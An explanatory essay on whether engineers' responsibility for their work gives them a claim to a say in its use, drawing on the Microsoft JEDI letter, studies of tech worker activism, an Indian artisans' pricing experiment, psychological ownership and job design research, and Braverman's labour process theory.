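# Engineers' Responsibility for the Uses of Their Work and Their Claim to a Say in Them

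## What engineers claim when they ask for a say in how their work is used

Engineers who work for a company rarely decide who will buy what they build or how the buyer will use it. Their employer decides, and usually owns the product too. Some engineers think they should still have a say, because they made the product and feel responsible for what it does. Their claim, called the claim over the product, is that making something entitles a worker to a say in its use. Chemists and bridge designers could make this claim as well as programmers, as could anyone else employed to make things. Much of the recent record comes from software and artificial intelligence (AI) companies, where staff have petitioned, refused assignments and resigned over contracts with armies, police forces and immigration agencies.

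### The JEDI letter

On 12 October 2018 a group calling itself "Employees of Microsoft" published an open letter on Medium asking the company not to bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract, or JEDI, a ten-year, $10 billion agreement for a single company to supply cloud computing to the US Department of Defense. According to Nextgov's *Microsoft workers urge company to pass on JEDI* (2018), the group wrote that many employees did not believe that "what we build should be used for waging war". The group also wanted Microsoft to adopt AI principles like the ones Google had published under pressure from its own staff. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid* reports that the group asked all employees of technology companies to find out "how your work will be used, where it will be applied" and to act on their principles.

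The employees gave several reasons, and only some of them concern having made the product. They wrote that they had joined Microsoft hoping to serve its stated mission of empowering people, not to help with "ending lives and enhancing lethality". Employees who had no part in building the product could also object that the company was no longer doing what they had joined it to do. The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* reported their further objection that closed negotiations and an opaque internal ethics body would leave the average employee unable to tell whether a piece of code served to harm or surveil anyone. Finally, they anticipated the reply that a competitor would take the contract if Microsoft did not, and said they would ask the competitor's workers to refuse it as well.

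The letter was anonymous, and the number of employees behind it is unknown. Microsoft said it could not verify who wrote it, although Medium confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had. Google had already announced that it would not bid for JEDI. The letter credited this to protests by Google's workers, but Google said that it could not be sure the project would fit its AI principles and that its cloud business could not then meet some of the requirements.

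Microsoft submitted its bid on the day the letter appeared. Two weeks later its president, Brad Smith, explained the decision in *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that the company wanted the people who defend the United States to have its best technology, and that employees who objected could look for work on another team, with the company's help. He also pointed out that civilian authorities control the American military, and argued that a company that leaves the defence market has less chance to shape the public debate about responsible use. Smith thus accepted that the makers of a technology have something to contribute to decisions about it, but he gave that role to the company, acting through democratic politics, and left individual engineers only a choice of projects.

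### Three grounds for a say

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021), the most direct study of how technology workers argue for a part in such decisions, also uses the JEDI letter as an example. It describes how companies that build or deploy AI systems deal with reports of harm. It sets malfunctions aside and treats harm as something that can come from a system working exactly as its designers intended, because people disagree about what is safe or fair. This matters for engineers in particular because their recognised authority covers whether a system works but does not extend to these disagreements.

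Their model has three steps. In *identification*, somebody notices the harm, usually a worker doing their job or an AI ethicist, an employee who studies systems for their potential to do damage. This can happen before any damage, as with JEDI, or years afterwards. In principle managers could identify harms too, but Nedzhvetskaya and Tan documented no such case. The *governance decision* determines how to manage the harm and who makes that choice. Management typically controls this step. Managers check whether an existing company rule fits and may consult the ethicists, but recognising a harm can threaten a profitable product. The final step, the *response*, depends on whether everyone accepts the diagnosis. If they do, somebody makes a technical fix, such as relabelling the data or changing the product. If they don't, workers may blow the whistle individually or act together through a petition,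 a strike or a lawsuit.

Microsoft employees foresaw a harm in the JEDI contract, but executives had already decided over the summer to pursue it, and the employees responded with an open letter. The dispute was over the employees' say in that decision. Microsoft invited them to report their concerns, but they wanted those concerns to change the outcome.

Workers who contest a decision in this way need a reason to think it is theirs to contest. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan find three such reasons in the public record: the workers are subject to the harm, they claim control over the product of their labour, and they know the system closely.

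Workers have a claim from subjection when they suffer the harm themselves. In 2020 British Uber drivers sued in the Netherlands over an algorithm that, they alleged, dismissed drivers in breach of European data protection law, and they presented more than a thousand individual cases. Their case depended on what the algorithm had done to them, so it did not matter that they had not designed it.

Workers can make a claim from knowledge when they understand the system better than the people in charge of it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give an example from 1986, when fourteen employees of the telephone company AT&T and thirty outside computer scientists wrote to President Reagan that the software for the planned "Star Wars" missile defence would be too prone to error to run responsibly. They argued that programs of that size always contain bugs and that nobody could fully test this one. Most of the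 signatories worked outside AT&T, but that did not weaken the argument, because it depended only on their expertise.

The JEDI employees objected to the purpose of the Pentagon's cloud, and they were connected to that purpose because they would be building the system. Their complaint differs from both of the others because they did not expect the system to injure them or predict that it would fail. A flawless system would have met the 1986 group's objection but strengthened the JEDI group's.

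The ground of a demand depends on the reason workers give, so the same demand can rest on different grounds. In June 2020 some 250 Microsoft employees emailed the company asking it to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. The demand resembled the one over JEDI, but the signatories wrote that they had witnessed or suffered police violence at peaceful protests, so Nedzhvetskaya and Tan class the email under subjection. People without engineering degrees also make the claim over the product. When Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) revised the chapter, they added the case of contract workers who labeled photographs of home interiors for an AI system. Some of the pictures showed people naked or changing clothes. The workers objected on an internal message board that these people might not know about the surveillance and that the work could be unethical.

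### How common the claim is

The chapter draws on an archive of more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. Twenty-five of them concern AI, the earliest from 2013. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan divide the workers involved into "designers", who build or apply AI systems, and "trainers", who supply data to those systems, do work in their place, or are directed by them, as ride-hailing drivers are. They also list the grounds for each action. The totals below, counted from their list, add up to more than 25 because seven actions appear under more than one ground.

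| Ground | Actions citing it | Citing it alone | Involving designers | Involving trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the product | 15 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Subjection to the harm | 11 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Close knowledge | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The claim over the product is the most common of the three, and designers make it in all fifteen cases except one, a list of demands from Google's AI ethicists. Trainers, by contrast, take part in every action that cites subjection except the Seattle police email. One plausible explanation is that workers appeal to whichever ground their position gives them. A driver whom an algorithm can dismiss can point to an injury, while a well-paid software engineer who dislikes a customer usually has none and appeals to authorship instead.

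These figures describe a small and uneven sample. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched only in English and included only actions that a news publication had reported. In the full archive, 84 per cent of actions took place in the United States, Canada, Europe or online, and 58 per cent at seven American corporations. Ten of the fifteen claims over the product come from Google or Microsoft. The archive has kept growing, and by March 2023 Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020) had documented 506 actions in *Collective Action In Tech*. Its keepers are also participants, as Collective Action in Tech describes itself as both an organising and a research project that aims to build a "counter-power" to the industry. Some of the classifications are also debatable. A 2019 letter asking Google to remove a think-tank president from its AI advisory council counts as a claim over the product, though it concerned who would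 advise the company and not any particular use of its engineers' work.

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers up to March 2025, counting both collective actions and individual ones such as resignations and leaks. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, so the chapter's data come largely from an unusually active period. Of the 153 actions Abdalla found, 28 per cent concerned pay, benefits and employment status, and 14 per cent concerned war or Palestine. The claim to a say over the product may therefore dominate disputes about AI but may not be what technology workers protest about most often. The two kinds of protest seem to be connected. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that activism on social issues at a company made activism over working conditions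 there more likely six months to a year later. They trace the social activism to a professional interest in doing socially beneficial work.

An archive of protests also cannot show how engineers in general feel. About 500 Microsoft employees signed the July 2018 petition against the company's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, and the company had more than 130,000 employees the following winter. The rest may have disagreed, or agreed but feared for their jobs, or never thought about it.

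### The argument in steps

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that workers claim a say over the product of their labour, but do not try to show that the claim is sound. They briefly suggest that workers may identify with the product strongly enough to feel responsible for seeing that it serves a good end, citing Aruna Ranganathan's study of artisans in southern India, among other work. In 2019, a group of Amazon employees campaigning on climate change wrote that "we have to take responsibility for the impact" of the company's business. AI researchers who opposed work for the oil industry called such uses of their research contrary to their "moral responsibilities".

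Spelled out, the reasoning from making to deciding has five steps:

1. Makers identify with the product they make.
2. Because they identify with it, they feel responsible for its use.
3. The feeling tracks a real responsibility.
4. Real responsibility for a use requires some control over that use.
5. So makers should have some say in the use.

The first two claims are psychological, and research on people at work can support or undermine them. The next two are moral, and no survey of engineers could establish them. The conclusion is about how companies should make decisions. An engineer can therefore be right about how it feels to have built something and still have no case for a say, if a later step in the argument fails.

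The most obvious weak point in the argument is the step from feeling responsible to being responsible. *Felt responsibility* is a worker's sense of being answerable for an outcome. *Moral responsibility* is being rightly open to praise, blame or demands for repair over it. Either can occur without the other. An engineer who ships a product knowing that a customer will misuse it may deserve blame but feel no responsibility, and conscientious people sometimes blame themselves for things they had no part in.

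A recent case shows how hard it can be to identify the source of a feeling of responsibility. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, worked on ways to run electricity grids with less energy. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Liguori felt "hypocritical" talking about such projects while nobody mentioned Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. (Google has said that its work with Israel is not directed at sensitive military workloads.) Liguori resigned over the company's military contracts, as *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October. The grid project was not part of Nimbus, so if responsibility for a product's use comes from making it, Liguori's unease about Nimbus was misplaced.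 But Liguori described the grid work as "building the nice face of the devil", which suggests a different connection, that good projects improve a company's reputation and the company can use that reputation elsewhere. That may create a real responsibility, but an accountant or a press officer could share it, because it would not come from having made the disputed product.

The step about control raises a different problem, because it can be read in two ways. It could mean that if people are going to hold engineers responsible for a use, fairness requires giving the engineers some control over it. Or it could mean that nobody is responsible for a use they don't control. An employer can accept the second reading and use it to argue against giving engineers a say. Microsoft could argue that because its engineers did not control whether it bid for JEDI, they bore no responsibility for the bid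 and therefore needed no say in it.

Engineers can answer that they control whether to write the code and whether to stay in the job, and that their responsibility comes from this control. This answer is good but limited. Engineers already have some control over their own labour, and that control suggests a right to withdraw it. They need a further argument to claim a say over what the company does with the finished product.

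### Standing and the forms of say

Employees with strong and well-informed views about a contract may still have no *standing* in the decision, meaning a recognised entitlement to take part in it. A retired general might understand the military uses of cloud computing better than anyone at Microsoft and still have no such entitlement. A shareholder can vote at the annual meeting without ever having read the contract. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use a related term from the sociology of professions when they say that workers claim "jurisdiction" over questions of AI governance. Engineers who base their claim on knowledge argue that the company would decide better if it listened to them. Those who base it on having made the product argue that their work entitles them to count in the decision, whether or not their advice improves it.

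How much engineers' views should count is a further question, since "some say" can mean at least five things. The most modest is *being told the use*, which means learning who the customer is and what the product is for. The JEDI employees complained that they lacked even this. Most of the other forms depend on it, because an engineer cannot object to a purpose that the company keeps secret. *Being heard* means that managers listen to objections before deciding, though they may still overrule them, as Microsoft did.

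*Refusing one's own part* means staying out of the work without losing the job. Smith's offer of a transfer came close, but it was company policy and depended on another team having an opening. Google DeepMind staff in London who are trying to form a union want something firmer. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that they hope for a collective agreement that gives them the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. Such a refusal protects the engineer's conscience but may not change the product, since a colleague can take over the task.

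*Vetoing the use* would stop the sale or deployment no matter who was willing to do the work. The JEDI letter was a petition for that result and had no power to impose it. *Sharing in the decision* gives workers a vote alongside others, who may outvote them. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports one version proposed by Emily Mazo, who studies labour organising in technology at Columbia University. Companies would be legally required to reserve board seats for elected representatives of their workers.

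These forms do not all need the same justification. Being told how the work will be used and refusing to take part concern the engineer's own contribution, and a fairly weak responsibility might justify them. A veto or a vote also binds other people, including colleagues who want to do the work, customers who want the product, and owners who bear the loss. They can reasonably ask why the engineers' sense of responsibility should settle the matter for them. In October 2018 Microsoft offered to listen to its employees and give them the chance of a transfer, but kept the decision for itself.

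## How people come to feel responsible for what they make

The argument that engineers should have a say in how their work is used begins with two psychological claims, that people identify with what they make and that this makes them feel responsible for its use. Researchers have studied related questions since at least the 1970s, but usually to explain why people work hard or accept low pay. Some of the clearest evidence that makers care where a product ends up comes from woodworkers in southern India.

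### The woodworkers of Channapatna

Ranganathan (2018), in *The Artisan and His Audience*, studied these woodworkers in Channapatna, a town of 60,000 people that has made lacquered wooden toys, household objects and jewellery for 300 years. About one inhabitant in ten sells these goods. Some are artisans, who make the goods and sell them from their own workshops. Others are traders, who buy from artisans and resell in shops along the highway.

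The research began with a puzzle, which Savchuk (2018) recounts in *What's the Value of Labor When It's a Labor of Love?* Artisans gave Ranganathan large discounts even though she was visiting from abroad, but usually charged her local assistant more for the same goods. Ranganathan wore handcrafted jewellery and clothes, while the assistant typically wore plastic jewellery and mass-produced clothing.

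Ranganathan spent eight months between June 2011 and March 2012 observing and interviewing artisans and traders at work. The artisans told her they could have left the trade long ago if they had wanted more money. They offered flowers and incense to their tools. They worked barefoot among wood splinters because they treated the workshop as a place of worship, and without safety glasses because glasses made it harder to see the wood. Ranganathan calls this *identification with work*, which means valuing work for itself and not only for the income.

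She also noticed *product attachment*, an affection for the finished pieces. One artisan compared making a piece to "bringing up a child". Many kept their most original pieces and would not sell them. They also cared what happened to the pieces they sold, and one artisan hoped customers would put his work on a centre table and not leave it on a dusty shelf. The traders felt no such attachment, and one said, "Today I sell one thing, tomorrow another, it's all the same."

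People can identify with their work without being attached to the product. A woodturner could love working at the lathe and not mind where the bangles go. The claim over the product needs something closer to attachment, because it concerns what happens after the work is finished.

### What the artisans charged

In May 2012 Ranganathan tested whether artisans would give up money to sell to people who appreciated their work. She trained six women in their early twenties to buy a pair of half-inch bangles, a popular product with a fairly standard production cost. Four of the women came from nearby towns. Two of these dressed as they normally would, and the other two wore handwoven cotton and handcrafted jewellery. The remaining two women, from Thailand and Mauritius, dressed as foreign tourists and spoke English. Sellers in the town regarded the foreigners and the women in handmade clothes as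 *discerning*, meaning that they knew about craft work and valued it.

The women visited 52 artisans and 25 traders in a random order and made 455 purchases. They all bargained from the same script, offering half the asking price, raising the offer by two rupees in each later round, and paying whatever the seller asked after the third round. The table gives the average opening price in rupees.

| Buyer | Artisans | Traders | Difference |
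|---|---|---|---|
| Local, ordinary clothes | 36.87 | 31.04 | +5.83 |
| Local, handmade clothes | 18.63 | 32.72 | −14.09 |
| Foreign | 28.15 | 45.30 | −17.15 |

Artisans asked the women in handmade clothes for 43 per cent less than traders did, and the foreigners for 38 per cent less. They asked the women in ordinary clothes for 19 per cent more. Ranganathan had expected them to charge these women the market price. She suggests that the extra was a "riff-raff penalty", charged because the artisans had to hand a treasured piece to someone who would not appreciate it. Bargaining hardly changed the pattern. The artisans' average income was half that of the traders, and by Ranganathan's rough calculation they could have earned 20 per cent more revenue without the discounts. *In the eyes of the beholder* (Ranganathan, 2020) concludes that bringing more tourists to craft towns may do little for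 artisans' incomes, because foreigners get the discount too.

The traders sold the same bangles to the same six women but had not made them. They charged the two groups of local women about the same and the foreigners much more, in line with what they thought each could pay. The artisans asked the foreigners for less than they asked local women in ordinary clothes. The traders' prices also help in interpreting the artisans' low prices for women in handwoven cotton. An artisan might quote such a woman a low price because he expects her to know what bangles usually cost, but a trader would have the same reason to lower the price, and the traders did not.

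Ranganathan could randomize which buyers went to which sellers, but not who became an artisan or a trader. The traders were richer and better educated than the artisans, and fewer of them were Muslim. The price differences remained when she adjusted for these characteristics. Even so, people who care less about money may be more likely to become artisans, in which case their attitude would not come from making things.

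To test whether attachment explained the discounts, Ranganathan compared artisans with one another. The craft has nine stages, from cutting the wood to selling the finished piece, and the average artisan did 6.4 of them himself. Some bought half-finished parts or paid others to do the finishing. About three in ten did their own lacquering and painting, the stages that leave the most room for creativity. Artisans who did more stages, and those who did their own lacquering and painting, gave discerning buyers larger discounts and charged other buyers more, even after Ranganathan allowed for differences in production cost. In a 2015 survey, artisans who were more involved in these ways also reported stronger attachment to their products.

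Ranganathan calls this indirect evidence, because attachment develops over years and she could not vary it in an experiment. The attachment could also come first, since an artisan already fond of his products may insist on doing every stage himself.

The artisans gave up part of a small income to influence where their products went, which is a stronger sign of concern than an answer on a questionnaire. But their concern was for the bangles, and they wanted buyers who would admire and look after them. The Microsoft employees who wrote the JEDI letter were worried about people whom the product might help to kill. These concerns can lead to opposite conclusions about the same customer. An army whose technicians understood a piece of software, admired it and maintained it well would be a discerning buyer in Ranganathan's sense. An engineer attached to the software might be pleased for that army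 to have it, while an engineer opposed to the war would not.

### Caring about the product for a wage

The artisans work for themselves, but people who work for others also care about what they produce. In *Creative Industries* (2000), on which Ranganathan draws, the economist Richard Caves treated this as a basic feature of creative work and called it "art for art's sake". Artists and performers care about the originality and technical skill of their work, including qualities that the paying public may not notice, and they will accept lower pay for the chance to do it well. Caves contrasted them with people in "humdrum" jobs, who care about their pay and conditions but not about the product.

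Software engineers resemble Caves's creative workers when they spend an extra day tidying code that no customer will read. Scientists may resemble them too, since Ranganathan cites earlier research in which some scientists chose lower-paying firms because those firms let them pursue and publish their own research. But they gave up money for freedom in how they worked and recognition from other scientists. An employee can care deeply about doing a job well and still have no view on who should be allowed to buy the result.

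### Feeling that something is "mine"

A theory of *psychological ownership* explains how employees might become attached to products that belong to their employer. Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* (2001), define it as the state of feeling that something is "mine", and argue that people can feel this about ideas, projects and organisations as well as objects. In *The State of Psychological Ownership* (2003), they trace the feeling to three motives: affecting one's surroundings, defining who one is, and having a place of one's own.

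Pierce and colleagues describe three routes by which a feeling of ownership develops. The first is control. The more people can shape or direct something, the more it seems to belong to them. Employees who have freedom in their jobs or take part in decisions should feel more ownership, while those in a centralised bureaucracy soon learn that nothing there is theirs. The second is intimate knowledge. Pierce and colleagues borrow the philosopher Simone Weil's example of a gardener who works in a garden for so long that he comes to feel it is his. An engineer who has maintained the same program for ten years may feel the same way. The third is investment of the self, through the time, ideas and energy people put into something. Creating a thing is probably the most powerful form of this, and Pierce and colleagues give product development teams as an example.

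Only the last of these routes has much to do with making, and even that one doesn't require making anything. A project manager can come to feel that a product is "mine" by controlling it, and a customer can come to feel the same by using it every day for years and knowing it well. If this feeling supported a claim to a say in how the product is used, many people besides engineers would have that claim.

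The theory also leaves unclear whether identification or responsibility comes first. Pierce and colleagues suggest that people who feel ownership are willing to take on more responsibility, which is the order the argument for a say requires. But they also expect responsibility to produce feelings of ownership. A mentor responsible for a junior colleague puts so much effort into the relationship that the colleague becomes "his" protégé. Similarly, an engineer might feel that a component is "mine" because a manager put them in charge of it. Finding that ownership and felt responsibility occur together would not show which caused the other.

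Psychological ownership can also make people behave badly. Pierce and colleagues describe a manager who feels that the organisation is hers and will not share information or decisions, and they compare her to a child who won't share toys with a younger sister. Later researchers have studied *territorial* behaviour, in which people mark something as theirs and guard it against others. An engineer might keep a program's workings obscure so that nobody else can change it, or fight a sensible plan to hand it to another team. That engineer may feel "I built this, so I should decide" as strongly as one who objects to a military contract. The strength of the feeling therefore does not show whether the objection is good, and whether attachment creates any entitlement is a separate moral question.

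Pierce and colleagues offered their account as a set of propositions for others to test. *Antecedents and Consequences of Collective Psychological Ownership* applies that account to teams and the products they create together. The researchers checked their measures of the three routes on samples of 210 and 140 team workers, then ran two further studies with 183 and 200 participants. They wanted to know whether shared ownership affects how people rate their team and whether they intend to leave it or champion its product. Championing a product usually means wanting more people to use it, whereas the engineers who protest over contracts want their company to turn a customer away.

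### Responsibility for results

Psychologists who study the design of jobs have measured felt responsibility more directly. In *Motivation through the Design of Work*, Hackman and Oldham (1976) proposed the job characteristics model to explain why some jobs make people want to do them well. They argued that people feel good about their work when they learn that they personally have performed well on a task they care about. For this to happen, they must find the work meaningful, feel responsible for its outcomes, and know how well it is going.

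Hackman and Oldham traced these states to five features of a job:

- *Skill variety* is the range of abilities that the job calls for.
- *Task identity* is the extent to which the worker completes a whole piece of work.
- *Task significance* is how much the job affects other people's lives or work.
- *Autonomy* is the worker's freedom in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it.
- *Feedback* is the information about performance that the worker gets from doing the job.

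They expected the first three to make work meaningful, autonomy to produce the feeling of responsibility, and feedback to supply knowledge of results. They combined the five into a motivating potential score:

Motivating potential = [(skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3] × autonomy × feedback

Suppose that an engineer rates each feature of a job from 1 to 7, and gives skill variety 6, task identity 4 and task significance 5, which average 5. With autonomy at 6 and feedback at 5, the score is 5 × 6 × 5 = 150. A new manager then starts to dictate the schedule and methods, and the engineer's rating for autonomy falls to 2. The score drops to 5 × 2 × 5 = 50. If task significance had fallen by four points instead, the score would have dropped only to 110. The formula thus treats autonomy as more important to motivation than any single source of meaning, which gives managers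 a reason to grant it.

Selling the engineer's product to an army need not lower any of these ratings. Autonomy covers how and when the engineer works, not the choice of customer. Task significance might even rise, since Hackman and Oldham define it by how much the work affects people, whether it helps or harms them.

Their measure of responsibility has the same limit. They define *experienced responsibility* as how far workers feel "personally accountable and responsible" for the results of their own work, and in the model those results are how well or badly the workers perform. Someone who builds face-recognition software may feel fully responsible for its error rate and never think about which police forces buy it. That engineer would score high on experienced responsibility but feel none of the responsibility that a claim to a say in the product's uses depends on.

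Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 different jobs at seven organisations. The data supported most of their predictions, but the one about responsibility had weaker support. Autonomy alone accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in experienced responsibility, and all five job features together accounted for 33 per cent. Each feature had a similar correlation with experienced responsibility, between 0.34 and 0.37. For autonomy, the correlation was 0.59 among employees with the strongest desire for personal growth at work and 0.11 among those with the weakest.

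An engineer with demanding and important work may therefore feel responsible for it without having had much control over it, so the feeling is a poor guide to how much control a person had. The evidence comes from questionnaires that employees filled in at one point in time, so it cannot establish what caused what. The formula is also rough, since a plain sum of the five ratings predicted motivation and satisfaction slightly better. On that measure, the engineer's score would fall only from 26 to 22.

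### What software developers feel responsible for

Recent research has found that software developers often feel responsible for their code, mostly for whether it works. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) valued feeling that they had written their code and were accountable for it, partly because people who know their code deeply feel able to fix it faster when something breaks. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) reports that engineers feel accountable to their teammates for the quality of their code. When an AI model reviews the code instead of a colleague, they feel accountable to their own professional standards.

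AI coding tools reduce how much of the code a developer writes, so they can also be used to test whether this responsibility depends on having made the thing. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which students who worked with ChatGPT considered 45 per cent of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81 per cent for students who worked without it. Half of the students without AI claimed to be the sole author, compared with two of the 29 who had used it.

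Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026), in *Whose Code Is It?*, found that as AI contributed more, developers became less comfortable telling technical reviewers that the code was theirs, but their willingness to accept accountability for software in live use stayed about the same. This suggests that people's sense of responsibility for a product does not come from identifying with it. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, concludes from this and related research that feeling ownership, claiming authorship and accepting responsibility can be separate judgments. Camargo imagines a developer who approves an AI-written change without reading it closely, after which the program crashes and a student cannot enrol at a university. The developer did not write the faulty line, but somebody still has to answer for the review and get the student enrolled.

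The study by Seo and colleagues had only 30 participants, and it measured accountability for systems in operation, not for a customer's purposes. Still, the result casts some doubt on the second step of the argument. The developers seem to have accepted responsibility because it was part of their job, and they accepted about as much for code that was largely not theirs. An engineer could argue that professional duty justifies a say, but that argument would differ from the claim over the product, and it would also cover people who check or maintain a system.

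Other engineers define their responsibility narrowly. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers for a 2023 study of how companies assemble AI systems from separately built parts. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they found that people took responsibility only for the components under their direct control, and could ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. A machine-learning engineer quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026) offered the excuse, "I am just using someone else's component." These engineers connect responsibility with making, as the claim over the product does, but they accept responsibility only for their own part and leave the use of the whole system to somebody else.

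### How employed engineers differ from artisans

The artisans of Channapatna own their bangles, set the price and meet the buyer. Employed engineers usually do none of these things, so generalising from the artisans to engineers is risky. Ranganathan makes the reverse point, that research on how employees identify with their work applies less well to self-employed people.

An artisan owns the bangle, so he can act on his attachment to it without asking anyone, and he bears the cost himself. Engineers who ask their company to refuse a contract are asking other people to bear most of the cost. Signing a petition is therefore weaker evidence of attachment than a poor craftsman's 40 per cent discount, although resigning may be stronger evidence. An artisan can also judge a buyer in person, whereas an engineer may first hear about a customer from a newspaper.

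Division of labour is a further difficulty. In Channapatna, artisans who did more of the nine stages themselves felt more attached to what they made. An engineer on a large cloud-computing service builds only a tiny part of it. If Ranganathan's finding carries over, people who build systems of that size should feel the least attachment to them, yet JEDI, which the protesters opposed, was a contract for such a system. Either creative involvement in a small part is enough to make people feel attached to the whole, or the protesters' concern had another source.

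They may have identified with their employer. *What's in a Software Engineering Job Posting?* (2025) examined 100 advertisements for software jobs and found appeals to a sense of purpose in 74 of them. Many of these described the company's impact on the world. Advertisements show what employers think will attract engineers, not what engineers go on to feel. But the JEDI employees complained that Microsoft was straying from its mission, as one would expect of people attracted by such appeals.

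Engineers may also identify with their craft. *Why Do We Code?* (2025) found that enjoyment and creativity motivate software engineers from their education through their careers. People who love a craft may object strongly to changes in how they work. In her 2014 doctoral thesis, *Working with your hands*, Ranganathan describes a project to mechanise a handicraft cluster in southern India, which officials hoped would increase exports. The workers judged the machines by the effect they would have on creative control, and few came into use. The dispute was about how to make the goods, not who would buy them.

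Microsoft offered to transfer engineers who objected to military work. An engineer's reaction to such an offer can help to distinguish these motives. Engineers devoted to their craft could accept happily if the new work was just as interesting. A transfer would not satisfy those attached to the product, because the army would still get it, or those who identified with Microsoft, because the company would still hold the contract.

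Objections to products an engineer never worked on are more informative, because attachment to the product cannot explain them. Sofia Liguori's resignation over Google's military contracts seems better explained by concern about what the company as a whole was doing.

Researchers could find out how common each motive is by using comparison groups, as Ranganathan did with the traders. They could ask three groups at one company about the same controversial customer: the engineers who built the product, engineers who worked on something else, and the staff who sell it. If the builders objected more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for differences in politics and seniority, making the product would probably be part of the reason. If all three groups objected equally, the employees might still have a good case against the contract, but it would not be based on having made the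 product.

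## How the organisation of work separates engineers from the purpose of their product

The artisans of Channapatna decide what to make, how to make it and whom to sell it to. An employed engineer usually decides only how to make a product, and sometimes not even that. Sociologists influenced by Karl Marx have tried to explain this difference by studying the *labour process*, the way employers organise and control work so that hired labour yields a product for them. If they are right, engineers lack a say in the use of their work partly because employers arranged work that way, and could arrange it differently.

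### The product that belongs to someone else

The theory goes back to a passage on "estranged labour" in Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. Marx argued that people put something of their lives into the things they make. A wage worker's product belongs to the employer, so the worker's effort goes into an object that somebody else controls. Marx wrote that the product confronts labour as "something alien, as a power independent of the producer". He thought that workers become poorer the more wealth they produce in this way.

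Marx's idea of estrangement resembles the idea of psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", but it concerns who controls the product rather than how the worker feels about it. A contented and well-paid engineer could therefore still be estranged from a product in Marx's sense. The product's purpose makes no difference either, so an engineer who writes hospital software for a wage is as estranged from it as one who writes missile software. Both can use Marx's argument to object to wage labour, but it offers the missile engineer no special grounds for objecting to missiles.

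### How planning became separate from doing

Employers who own the product still depend on people who may understand the work better than they do. A firm needs its workers to produce more value than it pays them in wages. According to *The rediscovery of the labour process*, the firm can lengthen the working day or get more from each hour by using machinery, applying science or reorganising tasks. Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, concentrated on how tasks are organised in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

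Braverman's main example is the work of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist in Taylor's day worked from a drawing of the part and decided for himself how to cut it. Taylor counted twelve variables in using a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. How the machinist handled them determined the quality of the part and the speed of the shop, so a manager who did not understand his choices could not tell whether the machinist was working slowly.

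In 1880 Taylor began a series of experiments at the Midvale Steel Company to find the best machine settings. They lasted 26 years, included at least 30,000 tests and used up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a kind of slide rule, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on it instead of their own judgment.

Braverman found three principles in Taylor's system of management. First, managers gather the knowledge workers used to hold. Second, they keep the planning for themselves, since Taylor wanted "all possible brain work" out of the workshop. Third, they use their monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step of the job and the time it should take. Braverman called the result the separation of *conception* from *execution*. It gives managers control, and it saves money because they can replace a skilled machinist with somebody cheaper.

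Taylor told a congressional committee that workers could not develop a science of their own work because they had neither the time nor the money for experiments. He argued that management, which paid for the research, should also carry it out. Braverman pointed out that employers own machines and factory buildings for the same reason. Employers could extend the argument to engineers, who learn much of what they know about a product on the company's time and with its equipment.

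But the machinist lost control only over the *means* of his work, or how he did the task. Even before Taylor, somebody else drew the part and chose the customer, so the machinist had never controlled the *ends*, or what the product was for and who got it. If he regained his old discretion, he could set the speed of the lathe, but he would still have no say in whether the part went into a tractor or a gun.

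### Why engineers fit the account awkwardly

Braverman's book changed how sociologists thought about work, but its influence later declined. *Defending Marx and Braverman* blames a general retreat from class analysis, hastened by the collapse of the Soviet Union. Engineers present a separate difficulty because they benefited from the change that Braverman described. Before there was an engineering profession, craftsmen both designed and made things, and he gives the railway pioneer George Stephenson as an example. Engineers took over the designing. If they now claim a say because they made the product, the workers who cut the metal can reply that they made it themselves and the engineers only gave them instructions.

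Braverman expected employers to divide up engineers' work too, once there were enough engineers to make it worthwhile. He placed them in the "middle layers" of employment, which he estimated at 15 to 20 per cent of American jobs. Engineers at the top of these layers merge into senior management, while at the bottom large drafting rooms resemble production lines. Petcoff and Tarnoff (2021), in *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power*, similarly describe many technology workers as well paid and identifying with management, although parts of their work are coming to resemble that of other wage workers.

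Managers often cannot dictate an engineer's every step, because engineers spend much of their time working out what the steps should be. In 1977 the economist Andrew Friedman described two strategies that managers use. Under *direct control* they supervise closely, threaten penalties and leave workers as little discretion as possible. Under *responsible autonomy* they give workers status and room for judgment, and try to win their loyalty so that workers use that judgment for the firm. Friedman argued that market conditions and workers' resistance push managers from one strategy towards the other.

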